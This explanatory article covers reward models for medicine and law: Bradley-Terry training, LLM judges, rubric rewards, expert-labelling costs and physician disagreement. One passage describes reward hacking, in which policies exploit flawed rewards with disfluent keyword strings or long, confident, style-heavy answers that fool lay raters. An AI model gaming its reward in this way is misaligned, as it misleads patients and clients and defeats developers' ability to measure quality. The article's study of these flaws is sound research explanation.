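# Reward Models for Expert Domains Such as Medicine and Law

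## How reward models work, and what changes when only experts can judge

A reward model is a model or procedure that scores an AI system's answers. Developers use the scores to train the system to give better answers, or to choose the best of several. They need reward models because most useful writing has no formula for quality. A program can check a sum but can't judge whether a summary is clear or advice is sound, whereas people can usually tell which of two attempts they prefer. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) dates learning from such human feedback to 2017 work on games and robots, and says it spread to text with a 2020 study of summarisation.

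*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual procedure in three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Second, they collect people's preferences between answers and fit a reward model to those preferences. Third, the language model, now called the policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Lambert calls the reward "at best a proxy objective", and much of the difficulty in medicine and law is that a high-scoring answer may not be one a competent professional would endorse.

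### From comparisons to a score

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same question and a label for the better one. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a question from the telemedicine site HealthTap, in which a user asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix their subcutaneous emphysema (air trapped under the skin). A doctor answered no, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which is treated with a tube that drains the air from around it. A language model's answer was that surgery might help, but without a guarantee. If a physician marks the doctor's answer as better, the two answers and that label form a preference pair.

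To turn many such labels into scores, developers mostly use a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden positive strength p, and that a judge picks A over B with probability p_A / (p_A + p_B). Writing each strength as e^r gives scores r that can take any value, which suits a neural network, and the formula becomes

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

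Suppose the reward model gives the doctor's answer 1.2 and the other answer 0.3. The difference is 0.9, and the sigmoid of 0.9 is 0.71, so the model puts the chance that a judge prefers the doctor's answer at 71%. The training loss for the pair is the negative natural logarithm of the probability of the label that the judge actually gave:

loss = −log sigmoid(r_preferred − r_rejected).

Here the loss is −log 0.71, or 0.34. Had the physician preferred the other answer, the probability would have been 0.29 and the loss 1.24. Training changes the model's parameters to lower the average loss over all pairs, so the largest corrections come from pairs where the model gave the rejected answer a high probability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this training as logistic regression on reward differences.

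The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing. A score of 1.2 therefore shows only that an answer ranks above one with 0.3, and both may be dangerous. A plain label also doesn't record how much better the winner is, so a clumsy phrase can count as much as a lethal dose. According to Lambert in *Lecture 2* of the course that accompanies the book, the developers of Llama 2 added a margin to the loss for strong preferences, then dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements at scale.

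*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists several other rough assumptions in the model: it does not allow ties, it assumes that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C will prefer A to C, and it reduces every aspect of quality to one number. *Lecture 8* of the same course points out that real preferences also drift during labelling and depend on how the question is framed. The formula is still used because it gives a simple loss that works well enough.

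### Scalar reward models, LLM judges and rubric rewards

This training directly produces a scalar reward model. Developers take a language model, add a small layer that outputs a single number at the end of the answer, and train it on preference pairs, typically in one pass through the data to avoid overfitting. The model is quick to run, but its scores come with no explanation, so a physician who disagrees with a score of 0.3 has no reasoning to examine.

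An LLM judge is a language model that compares or grades answers in text. A developer can prompt it to explain which answer is better and end with a verdict, or fine-tune it for the task. Lambert reports that such judges tend to trail trained reward models on benchmarks but are cheaper to set up. The ranking depends on the benchmark, though. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the best scalar reward model picked the preferred answer in 93.8% of cases on RewardBench, a general test, while GPT-4o, now an old model, did so in 86.7%. On RM-Bench, which is designed to detect reward models that are swayed by style, the same scalar model scored 67.3% and GPT-4o scored 72.5%.

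A judge's written explanation may not be the basis of its verdict, so an expert who audits the explanation may not be checking how the judge reached the verdict. Training a judge to give better verdicts can also make its reasons less accurate. Chen and colleagues trained a judge that wrote its own criteria, compared the answers on each, and then gave a verdict. When they rewarded only correct final verdicts, verdict accuracy rose from 72.8% to 74.9%, but accuracy on the individual criteria fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. When they also rewarded correct intermediate judgements, verdict accuracy reached 76.7% and accuracy on the criteria reached 65.8%.

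A rubric reward starts from a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer to a given question. An LLM judge gives a verdict on each criterion, and a rule known as aggregation combines the verdicts into one value. The simplest rule, which Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write out, is a weighted sum:

reward = w_1 × s_1 + w_2 × s_2 + … + w_K × s_K,

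where s_k is the score on criterion k and w_k its weight. An invented rubric for the emphysema question might give 5 points for stating that surgery is not the treatment, 3 for naming a collapsed lung as the usual cause and 2 for mentioning the drainage tube. The doctor's answer earns all 10. An answer that explains the collapsed lung and the tube correctly but still recommends the operation earns 5, half marks for advice that gets the patient's actual question wrong. An expert can at least see why, and change the weights or add a rule that such an error cancels the rest. The price is that somebody has to write the rubric, and its wording can be vague in ways that a judge resolves differently from its author.

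### How the reward shapes the answers

The easiest way to use a reward model is best-of-n selection, which leaves the policy unchanged. The policy generates n answers to a question, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the top-scoring one. Developers can also fine-tune the policy on the top-scoring answers, which is called rejection sampling. Lambert gives 10 to 30 or more answers per question as a normal range for this. With too few, the selection is noisy.

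Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method in which the policy writes several answers to one question and is updated according to their relative rewards. In the standard version, the training program subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the group's spread. Four answers with rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 average 0.5, so the update makes the last two more likely and the first two less likely, with the strongest push on the 0.2 and 0.8 answers. If all four receive the same reward, the policy learns nothing from the comparison, which is a practical argument against coarse scoring. Developers usually also subtract a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point, to discourage strange answers that earn high rewards. GRPO is the most common choice among the rubric methods that Shan and Shao tabulate.

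Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It keeps the Bradley-Terry loss but replaces each answer's score with a constant times the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the starting model. Lowering the loss raises the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's. Mistakes in the labels then pass directly into the policy, with no intermediate model to test first. Developers can still use a reward model to produce the labels, as Chen and colleagues did with their judge.

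Whichever method developers choose, the policy moves towards whatever earns a high reward, even where the reward is flawed. Reward hacking occurs when the policy raises its reward without improving what the designers wanted to measure, or while making it worse. Gehrmann recounts early cases in which developers rewarded word overlap with a reference text and got the right words in disfluent strings. Later reward models have had subtler flaws, such as giving higher scores to longer or more confident answers and favouring style over content. A policy that exploits these flaws produces long, confident, well-organised answers, and readers without training in the subject have little besides those qualities to judge by.

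### Two measures of agreement

Pairwise accuracy is the share of preference pairs on which a reward model picks the answer labeled as better. Guessing gives 50%. Accuracy is measured against the labels, so repeating a rater's mistake counts as correct. The measure also ignores how far apart the two answers' scores are, which Gehrmann suggests may help explain why reward-model benchmark results often fail to predict how well the trained policy performs.

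Kappa measures agreement between raters beyond what chance would give:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two physicians agree on 75% of pairs where chance alone would give 50%, kappa is 0.25 / 0.50, or 0.5. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The correction for chance matters most when one verdict is much more common than the other. If two physicians each call 90% of answers safe, they would agree on 82% by chance, so an observed agreement of 85% gives a kappa of only 0.17. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), an LLM judge and medical experts reached a kappa of 0.649 on whether open-ended answers were correct. By convention that is substantial agreement, but the judge relied more on surface overlap with the reference answer and often missed errors of context.

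### What changes in medicine and law

Everything so far assumes that the person who labels a pair can tell which answer is better. Most people can't do that for the emphysema question. Lung volume reduction is a real operation for the lung disease emphysema, and only someone who knows that air under the skin is a different condition will see that "possibly" is the wrong answer. Shekar and colleagues showed lay people medical answers without naming the source. The raters judged 81% of the doctors' answers valid, and 87% of the AI answers that physicians had graded as low in accuracy, a difference that was not statistically significant. They were also about as inclined to follow the inaccurate AI advice as the doctors' advice. The AI answers came from GPT-3, which is long out of date, so the result is better evidence about the raters than about current systems.

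A small study of later models, *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), points the same way. Five physicians and ten lay people rated answers from ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The physicians' ratings for accuracy, completeness and potential harm differed clearly between the three models, while the lay people rated all three favourably and barely distinguished them. However, the lay people were scoring trustworthiness and ease of understanding, so this is only indirect evidence that they missed errors.

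In law, some questions also have no known answer to check a response against. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) compares advice from ChatGPT-4o and UK lawyers, including on the case of a tenant whose landlord had promised that a dog was fine but now threatened eviction under a "no pets" clause. ChatGPT replied fluently that verbal consent could amount to a waiver or variation of the contract if the tenant had evidence, and named two statutes. The lawyer said an oral change to the lease would be hard to argue and that the argument depended on whether the lease allowed changes only in writing. If it did, a Supreme Court ruling would make that restriction binding; if not, the tenant had a case to argue. No answer key can settle who would win, but a good answer identifies the fact on which the dispute depends, and a lay reader will not notice if it is missing. Across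 18 such cases, lay people who did not know the source were more willing to act on ChatGPT's advice than on the lawyers' (7.23 versus 6.74 on a nine-point scale), and a second experiment replicated the result. The experiments did not measure legal correctness, but willingness to act is close to what a lay preference label captures.

The obvious remedy is to have professionals do the labelling, but this is expensive. *JudgmentBench* (2026) contains 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise preferences on 30 legal tasks. It estimates their cost at about $48,500, or roughly $16 a judgement, valuing the time of attorneys at large firms at $1,000 an hour and other annotators' time at $125. At that rate, the 109,000 general-purpose preference pairs that Chen and colleagues gathered would cost about $1.7 million.

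Professionals may also lack the specific knowledge needed to judge an answer. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts from neighbouring fields agreed with an LLM judge on the relevance of long answers 43.3% of the time, and experts in the exact subject 54.7%. When asked to review the disagreements, those from neighbouring fields more often accepted the judge's answer, while the subject experts tended to treat the difference as a matter of opinion. Even well-matched specialists can disagree with one another, and the physicians in the study by Afolabi and colleagues agreed only moderately. Experts' preferences can also differ from those of the patients and clients who will read the answers.

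Errors do more harm in expert domains than in ordinary chat. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a US damages claim against an airline, a lawyer relied on court decisions that a language model had invented, and the court rebuked him. A reward that favours fluency over correctness would make such answers more common. Gehrmann cites evidence that reinforcement learning can also produce errors that people find increasingly difficult to detect, so a rater who was expert enough at the start of training may not be by the end.

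## Collecting expert judgements: comparisons, rubrics and corrections

Developers can ask a professional to choose between two answers, score answers against existing criteria, or write the criteria. They can also record each time a professional departs from an AI system's recommendation during normal work. The effort ranges from a click or two to nearly twenty minutes, and the resulting data suit different kinds of reward model.

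### Choosing between answers and scoring them

A choice between two answers is quick to make and can be used directly in Bradley-Terry training, but it produces a winner even when both answers are wrong. Developers can also ask whether each answer is correct. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025), which tested reward models for systems that read images as well as text, did this for open-ended questions. Three annotators judged whether each answer was correct and then which was better, and the researchers dropped pairs without a clear majority for one answer. For exam-style questions, specialists checked the reasoning behind answers that matched the answer key, and the researchers removed 40% of the samples because that reasoning was flawed.

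When experts score an answer against a rubric, they judge whether it meets each criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 such judgements, made by 186 physicians for HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations. Usually two physicians judged the same case. Physicians marked the criterion as met in 77% of judgements. Scorers can report only on what the criteria mention, so a physician who notices a dangerous error that no criterion covers cannot record it. In a comparison, the same physician could prefer the other answer.

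### Writing the criteria

OpenAI developed HealthBench with 262 physicians across 60 countries, according to *HealthBench*, Inspect Evals' documentation for an open-source version of the test. The test contains 5,000 realistic conversations, and the physicians wrote criteria for each one. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which describes a Chinese counterpart, reports that HealthBench has 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion adds points for something a good answer should do or subtracts points for a fault. An LLM judge applies the criteria, and the score is the points earned divided by the total positive points.

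Inspect Evals illustrates the scoring with a woman who has type 2 diabetes, is about to start insulin and fears needles. An answer to her can earn 5 points for explaining why she needs insulin, 7 for safety monitoring, 6 for addressing her fear and 4 for referring her to a clinician about dosing. It loses 8 for invented clinical information and 2 for being too technical. An answer that does everything right scores 22 out of 22. If it also invents clinical details, it scores 14 out of 22, or 0.64. A truthful answer that omits her fear and the referral about dosing scores 12 out of 22, or 0.55. The physicians who set the points therefore decide how much fabrication a thorough answer can contain and still score well.

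The criteria also reflect what their writers chose to cover. In HealthBench, 39% concern completeness, 33% accuracy and 16% awareness of context, such as asking for missing information. The rest cover communication and following instructions. These percentages count criteria rather than points, but they suggest that a thorough answer can score higher than a brief one. This may help explain why physicians who wrote answers without AI help scored just 0.13. Physicians scored 0.437 on HealthBench Professional, a successor with 525 cases selected from 15,079 real conversations between clinicians and an AI system, according to *MDIA* (2026). Physicians who can specify a good answer do not necessarily write one that meets the specification, so developers may benefit more from having them write criteria than example answers.

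The closest equivalent for law and finance is *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), from the data company Scale AI. Its researchers recruited 182 professionals. The legal experts held a law degree, and the finance experts had a master's degree, a chartered analyst qualification or at least six years' experience. They wrote 500 legal and 600 financial tasks from questions that they, their colleagues or their clients would actually ask. In about 30% of tasks, the expert built up the question over several exchanges with a chatbot. The researchers encouraged experts to hint at the relevant jurisdiction, because the right legal answer often depends on it and a vague question makes the criteria more subjective.

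Each task has 10 to 30 criteria, 19,356 in total. The instructions required every criterion to be correct, test one thing, contain all the information a grader needs, and have a yes-or-no answer that most readers would agree on. Together, the criteria had to cover a perfect response without penalising the same mistake twice. Experts assigned each criterion to one of six levels, from critically important to critically detrimental, and then chose a weight within that level. Weights range from −10 to 10, excluding zero. For example, one negative criterion penalises discussing an irrelevant section of the US tax code.

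A second expert reviewed and edited each task, and software checked the criteria against the rules. An independent expert then marked each criterion as valid or not, and agreed with the author on 93.9% of them. This is good evidence that the individual criteria are sensible, but weaker evidence about the weights or about what the author left out, because the independent expert judged only the criteria already on the list.

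Developers can also test whether a rubric reproduces its author's preferences. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, did this with 20 clinicians and software that turns recorded consultations into medical notes. Each clinician compared three to five notes for the same consultation, marked the best and the worst, and then wrote a rubric. An LLM judge used the rubric to score both notes three times, and the researchers accepted it only if the best note's lowest score beat the worst note's highest. Of 5,797 rubrics, 3,060 passed. The test catches rubrics that miss what the clinician cared about, but it uses only the best and worst notes, so it reveals little about how well a rubric separates notes of similar quality. Clinicians found treatment plans, the attribution of statements to speakers and patients' emotions hardest to turn into criteria.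 One complained of having to find "a distinction without meaningful difference".

### A direct comparison with lawyers

It is hard to tell whether experts judge better by choosing between answers or by scoring them, because each method is itself a definition of quality. *JudgmentBench* avoids this problem by using answers written to differ in quality. Its 30 tasks come from a private set that the legal AI company Harvey compiled, and include redrafting an indemnity clause in a client's favour and preparing questions for a first client interview. For each task, the researchers prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write excellent, good and intermediate answers. Each prompt set a single level for analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgement and nuance. The model wrote 50 versions at each level.

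The 51 lawyers had between 3 and 35 years of experience, with a median of 10. Eleven worked at two large US firms, and the other 40 came through a data company, Snorkel AI. For each task, a lawyer received one answer from each level and either scored all three against an expert-written rubric or chose one answer from each of the three possible pairs. Lawyers switched methods with each new task, so nobody used both methods on the same task.

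When choosing between two answers, the lawyers picked the one from the higher level 66.9% of the time. Rubric scores put the higher-level answer ahead 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. The gap widened when the researchers pooled all the judgements on a task to rank the three levels. The average rank correlation with the intended order was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics, where 1 is a perfect match and −1 is a complete reversal. Comparisons were also faster, taking a median of 1.92 minutes against 4.73 for rubrics.

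Pooling helps comparisons so much because individual mistakes tend to cancel out. If each lawyer is right two times in three and the mistakes are independent, the pooled judgement of a few dozen lawyers will nearly always give the right order. Averaging more rubric scores only gives a more precise estimate of whatever the rubric measures. Here, when answers from different levels were compared on a single criterion, they received the same points about three quarters of the time. This may be because the criteria listed points to cover, while the prompts varied how deeply the answers treated them. A different set of rubrics might have done better.

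The main caveat is that the higher-level answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs, so a lawyer who always picked the longer answer would have looked almost perfect. The researchers therefore brought back 12 of the lawyers for 300 further comparisons, in which they kept each excellent answer but regenerated the weaker one to be longer. The excellent answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

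To estimate how much of the original advantage went with length, the researchers assumed that being longer helps an answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it. If L is the contribution of length and Q that of everything else, then

0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L and 0.437 = 0.5 + Q − L.

Solving these gives L = 0.133 and Q = 0.070. Length accounts for about 66% of the original 20-point advantage, but the share not due to length could be anywhere from 6% to 57%. Some of the length effect may be legitimate, since careful legal analysis often takes more words, and the regenerated answers may also have changed in other ways. With length balanced, the estimated win rate is 57%, not far above the 54.2% for rubric scores. These two figures come from different samples, and length may also have influenced the rubric scores, but the advantage of comparisons is clearly less secure than the headline results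 suggest.

The quality levels were also artificial, because the prompts raised or lowered all six qualities together, while a real brief may be thorough but imprecise. The tasks cover only the work of large US firms, and the researchers did not train a reward model on either kind of data. Rubrics are also easier to audit than recorded preferences, an advantage the experiment did not measure. The length result suggests that developers who choose comparisons should match the answers in each pair for length, or make sure that the better answer is often the shorter one.

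### What a judgement costs

The earlier figure of about $16 a judgement in *JudgmentBench* ($48,500 over 3,069 judgements) is a value placed on the lawyers' time, not money spent, as some lawyers worked unpaid. They worked for 242 hours and 15 minutes, so the average rate was about $200 an hour. Time from large firms was valued at $1,000 an hour and the rest at $125, which implies that roughly 21 hours from the large firms account for over 40% of the total. If all the time were valued at $125 an hour, the figure would fall to about $10 a judgement, and at $1,000 it would rise to $79.

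*ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a far lower cost for medicine, at $15,172.80 for 7,034 examples, or $2.16 each. The physicians spent 5.4 minutes on each example, slightly longer than the lawyers' average of about 4.8 minutes per judgement, but earned only $24 an hour. At that rate the lawyers' judgements would have cost $1.90 each, so the difference in cost comes from the hourly rate.

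Each example in *ClinAlign* also combines several judgements. Three physicians chose between two answers, another corrected a rubric drafted by a language model, and an independent physician audited the result. Each step works out to about a minute, which is little time to read two medical answers carefully. The table uses a rate of $100 an hour for all the jobs, as Shah and colleagues assumed for their clinicians.

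| Job | Source | Expert time | Cost at the source's rate | Cost at $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two legal answers | *JudgmentBench* | 1.9 min (median) | about $6 | $3.20 |
| Score a legal answer against a rubric | *JudgmentBench* | 4.7 min (median) | about $16 | $7.90 |
| Label a medical pair three times, then correct and audit a drafted rubric | Lyu and colleagues | 5.4 min (mean) | $2.16 | $9.00 |
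| Write a rubric for a clinical note | Shah and colleagues | 17.7 min (mean) | $29.50 | $29.50 |

Rates vary widely even for similar work. Yasunaga and colleagues, for example, offered their annotators $250 an hour. The cost per scored answer also depends on how often developers reuse a rubric. Shah and colleagues tested seven versions of their software, with ten notes per case from each version, so they could use each rubric on 70 notes. The clinician's share of the cost was therefore 42 cents a note, plus the LLM judge's fees. A comparison, by contrast, covers only the two answers the expert sees, and developers must collect enough comparisons to train a scalar reward model before they can score new answers.

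### Learning from corrections at work

Clinicians already judge AI output when they accept, change or reject a drug, test or referral that software recommends. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, propose treating each override as a preference pair in which the clinician's action is preferred to the software's recommendation. Modified recommendations are especially informative. If a clinician keeps the drug but halves the dose, the change shows that the recommendation was nearly right but the dose was too high.

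These preferences need no paid annotators. Singh and colleagues, who work at a company called Altitude, estimate that a clinician with 200 chronically ill patients handles 400 to 600 recommendations a week. Fifty such clinicians would generate at least 500,000 records in six months, including acceptances. However, the software has to record what the clinician did instead of following a recommendation and link it to the patient's later health, and these functions are difficult to add to an existing system.

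Singh and colleagues' proposal grew out of work in one live deployment, but they do not report trial data, a trained reward model or effects on patients. Their estimates of volume are illustrative, and they say that validation is under way.

The main difficulty is that clinicians override good recommendations as well as bad ones. Singh and colleagues distinguish five types of override. Several of their examples involve SGLT2 inhibitors, drugs that reduce hospital admissions for heart failure.

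| Type | Example | Use in training |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The patient has told the clinician about missed medication that is not in the record | Add the missing information to the system's picture of the patient |
| Judgement | An experienced doctor rejects the drug because the patient's potassium is too high | Full weight in the reward model |
| Workflow | The clinician agrees but has no time to counsel the patient today | No weight |
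| Protocol | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval | Add the rule to the system's picture of the setting |
| Capability | A nurse practitioner has never started the drug and refers the patient instead | Reduced weight in the reward model, full weight in a separate model of clinicians' skill |

Clinicians do not label their overrides this way, so the software would have to infer the type. It could use the action they took, their past overrides, what skilled colleagues did with similar recommendations, and any reason they selected from a menu. Many overrides would fit more than one type, so the proposal assigns each override a probability for every type.

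A second weight depends on the clinician's estimated skill in the relevant area, from 0 to 1:

weight = b_0 + b_1 × skill.

This weight is meant to prevent what Singh and colleagues call suppression bias. Suppose that 50 clinicians receive a correct recommendation to start the drug. Thirty-five lack the confidence to do so and refer the patient to a cardiologist, while 15 skilled clinicians accept. An ordinary reward model would learn that referral is better, and the software would stop recommending the drug. If the first group has a skill of 0.2 and the second 0.9, then setting b_0 to 0.1 and b_1 to 1 gives them weights of 0.3 and 1.0. Counted as weighted votes, referral gets 10.5 and the drug gets 15, so the software keeps recommending the drug. If b_0 is 1 and b_1 is 0.5, referral gets 38.5 and the drug about 22, so the software still learns the wrong lesson. Whether the weighting works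 therefore depends on b_0 and b_1, which nobody has yet fitted to data.

An override may also reflect the setting. Where insurers pay for each visit, a referral brings in revenue and shifts responsibility, so a capable doctor may refer a patient they could treat. Or the clinic may lack the staff or monitoring to start the drug safely. Acceptances can be just as misleading, because a clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations may barely be reading them.

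The proposal rates clinicians' skill by how well the current reward model predicts their choices, so an expert who rightly disagrees with a bad model would appear unskilled. Singh and colleagues would check the trained model against patients' outcomes. But sicker patients are more likely both to be referred and to do badly, so separating the effect of a decision from the severity of the illness takes careful causal analysis. A wrongly suppressed recommendation could also stay suppressed, because clinicians can't accept advice that the software no longer shows. Even if these problems were solved, the result would be a reward for clinical actions, and scoring written answers to patients would still require other data.

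### Language models as substitute experts

Using a language model in place of the expert would remove most of the cost, but how well this works depends on the task. Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, gave six models 1,000 multiple-choice labelling items from finance, law and biomedicine, along with the instructions written for the original experts. Among the models without built-in reasoning, the best average agreement with the experts' labels was 69%. Performance varied widely even within law, reaching 87% on one dataset and never passing 48% on another. Prompting the models without built-in reasoning to reason step by step lowered their average accuracy, and the two reasoning models were rarely significantly better. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the results don't show what current models can do, but they do show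 that success on one legal task is a poor predictor of success on another.

Scoring answers against detailed criteria is a more promising task to delegate to models. Akyürek and colleagues had two experts and several models grade the same answers on 101 tasks. The experts' kappa with each other was 0.589. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini reached about 0.60 with the experts, while Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 0.535. The better models agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, though that agreement was only moderate. The criteria already contained much of the professional knowledge, so the models had to supply less of it themselves.

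Models did less well at matching lawyers' overall ranking of answers. In *JudgmentBench*, the ranking that GPT-5.4 produced from comparisons had an average correlation of 0.375 with the lawyers' ranking, while the smaller GPT-5.4-mini reached 0.611. With rubrics, the correlations were 0.200 for GPT-5.4 and 0.242 for GPT-5.4-mini. Like the lawyers, eight models from several providers recovered the intended quality levels better by comparing answers than by scoring them. Penalties were one reason GPT-5.4 did poorly with rubrics. It gave better answers more positive points but also deducted more from them under negative criteria, and ignoring the deductions substantially improved its rankings.

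The largest saving would come from having models write the rubrics. Shah and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 write one for each of their 823 cases, for about $14 in total, or 2 cents each. They then ranked ten notes per case with each rubric and measured agreement by Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. For the first four versions of the software, two clinicians' rubrics agreed better with each other (0.47 to 0.57) than a clinician's did with the model's (0.34 to 0.44). For the last three versions, a clinician's rubric agreed with the model's (0.42 to 0.46) at least as well as with another clinician's (0.38 to 0.43).

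Part of this convergence came from improvements in the notes. Once most of them scored close to the maximum, any two rubrics had trouble ranking them consistently. Shah and colleagues attribute the rest to better rubrics from the model, but they describe only one set of o3 rubrics, so the improved notes are a more likely cause. The same LLM judge also applied both kinds of rubric, which may have made their rankings more alike. The study covers only the accuracy of clinical notes, and the company that makes the software funded it. Shah and colleagues still want clinicians to write some rubrics as a standard for checking the model's, but they don't say how many would be needed.

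## Disagreement among experts and how a reward model can learn from it

When two experts judge the same answer differently, the developer still needs a training target for the reward model. The best target depends on why they disagree. One expert may have misread the answer, the question may omit a fact both needed, or the experts may have different ideas of good practice.

### Why physicians disagree about the same answer

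Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 HealthBench judgements covering 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one criterion. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Overall, they judged the criterion met 77% of the time, and two physicians guessing at that rate would disagree on about 35% of cases. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore a little under 0.4.

Borgohain and Mariathas divided the variance of these labels, a measure of how much they differ, into three parts. Consistent differences between physicians, such as one being stricter than the rest, accounted for 2.4%. Differences between criteria, some of which are harder to meet, accounted for 15.8%. Neither explained the remaining 81.8%. Removing unusual graders would therefore do little to reduce disagreement. When the researchers dropped the votes of the seven most atypical physicians, the disagreement rate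 fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

The residual includes real differences between answers as well as disagreement. If one answer clearly meets a criterion and another clearly fails it, the labels vary even though the physicians agree. The two sources can be roughly separated using the published figures. When two people label the same case, the variance within the case is on average half their disagreement rate, or about 0.11 here. The total variance is 0.18, so disagreement about the same case makes up about 60% of it. Nearly all of that disagreement falls in the residual, which leaves a little over 20 of the residual's 82 percentage points for differences between answers on which the physicians agreed. Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the whole residual as noise, which overstates the noise.

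The physicians may have disagreed because they react differently to details of a particular case, or because each physician is inconsistent from one day to the next. No physician judged the same case twice, so the data can't separate these two causes. Inconsistency could be substantial. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked again at breast biopsies with atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer) and repeated their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

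Disagreement among physicians is also hard to predict. No two medical specialties differed reliably in their disagreement rates, and a model that used the full text of each case did no better than guessing. Missing information was one of the few useful predictors. For 8,526 cases, a separate group process had already recorded what kind of uncertainty each question involved. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the question lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% where there was no uncertainty (odds ratio 2.55). Where the question was complete but the medicine itself was uncertain, they disagreed on 13.4%, almost the same as with no uncertainty (odds ratio 1.01). A likely reason is that physicians can agree that the evidence is unsettled and that a good answer should include this, but when a question omits the patient's age or medication, each physician may imagine a different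 patient.

Developers can act on this by asking experts what information a question lacks before asking which answer is better. They can then add the missing facts or, if real users will also leave them out, reward answers that ask for them. The type of uncertainty explained only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, because physicians agreed on most of the incomplete questions and still disagreed on some complete ones. But that figure measures how well the type of uncertainty predicts disagreement in individual cases, and the practical gain could be larger. If missing information caused the whole difference, lowering the disagreement rate on incomplete questions to 13.2% would remove about 500 of some 1,640 disagreements, or 31%. The true gain is probably smaller, because criteria about whether an answer sought enough context were the most disputed in HealthBench and may be hard to judge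 however well the developer words the question.

### Experts with different standards

HealthBench's narrow yes-or-no criteria leave little room for a physician's general outlook, but broader ratings leave more. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI answers about mental health on eight five-point scales, after a 90-minute session to align their use of the scales. The intraclass correlation, which is the share of variation in ratings that reflects differences between the answers rather than between the raters or chance, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. Values under 0.40 conventionally count as poor. The psychiatrists disagreed particularly widely on answers about suicide and hallucinations, and least on answers about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

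The lowest value was for how clearly an answer stated the AI system's limits. One psychiatrist gave 92% of answers a 2 for this because the answers did not explicitly remind users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. A colleague thought it was enough for an answer to suggest professional help and not claim to provide therapy. The stricter psychiatrist gave a 2 to 96% of the answers that this colleague gave a 4. In interviews, one of the three put avoiding harm first, another wanted answers that would keep people seeking help, and the third stressed users' cultural background.

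Preference pairs would remove some of this disagreement. A psychiatrist who scores harshly might give both answers a 2, but that harshness doesn't affect which one the psychiatrist prefers. Experts would still disagree about which answer is better in some cases, such as when one directly instructs the person to call a crisis line and the other is warmer and keeps the person talking.

Experts' written standards may not be enough for a model to reproduce their judgements. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) studied nine specialists in language technology and IT who scored business proposals. The researchers tried to make a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, give the same scores as each expert. Without adaptation, its scores exactly matched one expert's 34% of the time and another's only 2%. They then edited the model's parameters using the experts' backgrounds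 and a few examples. Adding the experts' own descriptions of their criteria reduced accuracy for seven of the nine and raised it for one.

Lin and colleagues suggest that much of the experts' knowledge is tacit, meaning they use it without being able to state it fully. The experts also described their criteria after scoring, so they may have been rationalising earlier decisions. But the editing method may instead have been bad at using written criteria. The gap between the easier and harder scales fits tacit knowledge better. After editing, the model matched 36% of scores for technical validity, which a reader can largely judge from the proposal, but only 4% for innovativeness, which requires knowledge of what already exists.

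The experts' judgements also shifted over time. When they rescored some proposals about three months later, 37.5% of the scores were unchanged, 37.5% had risen by a point and 25% had fallen by a point. These percentages are all multiples of one eighth, so the sample may have been very small. At most, the study suggests that expert judgements in medicine and law might also shift, though guidelines and statutes may keep them steadier.

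### The agreement ceiling

If experts disagree with one another, no reward model can agree with all of them. The agreement ceiling is the highest agreement with individual experts that any model could reach. In the data of Lyu and colleagues, three physicians were unanimous on 55.2% of pairs and split two to one on the other 44.8%. A model that always picks the majority's answer agrees with a randomly chosen one of the three every time on unanimous pairs, and two times in three on split pairs:

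0.552 × 1 + 0.448 × 2/3 = 0.85.

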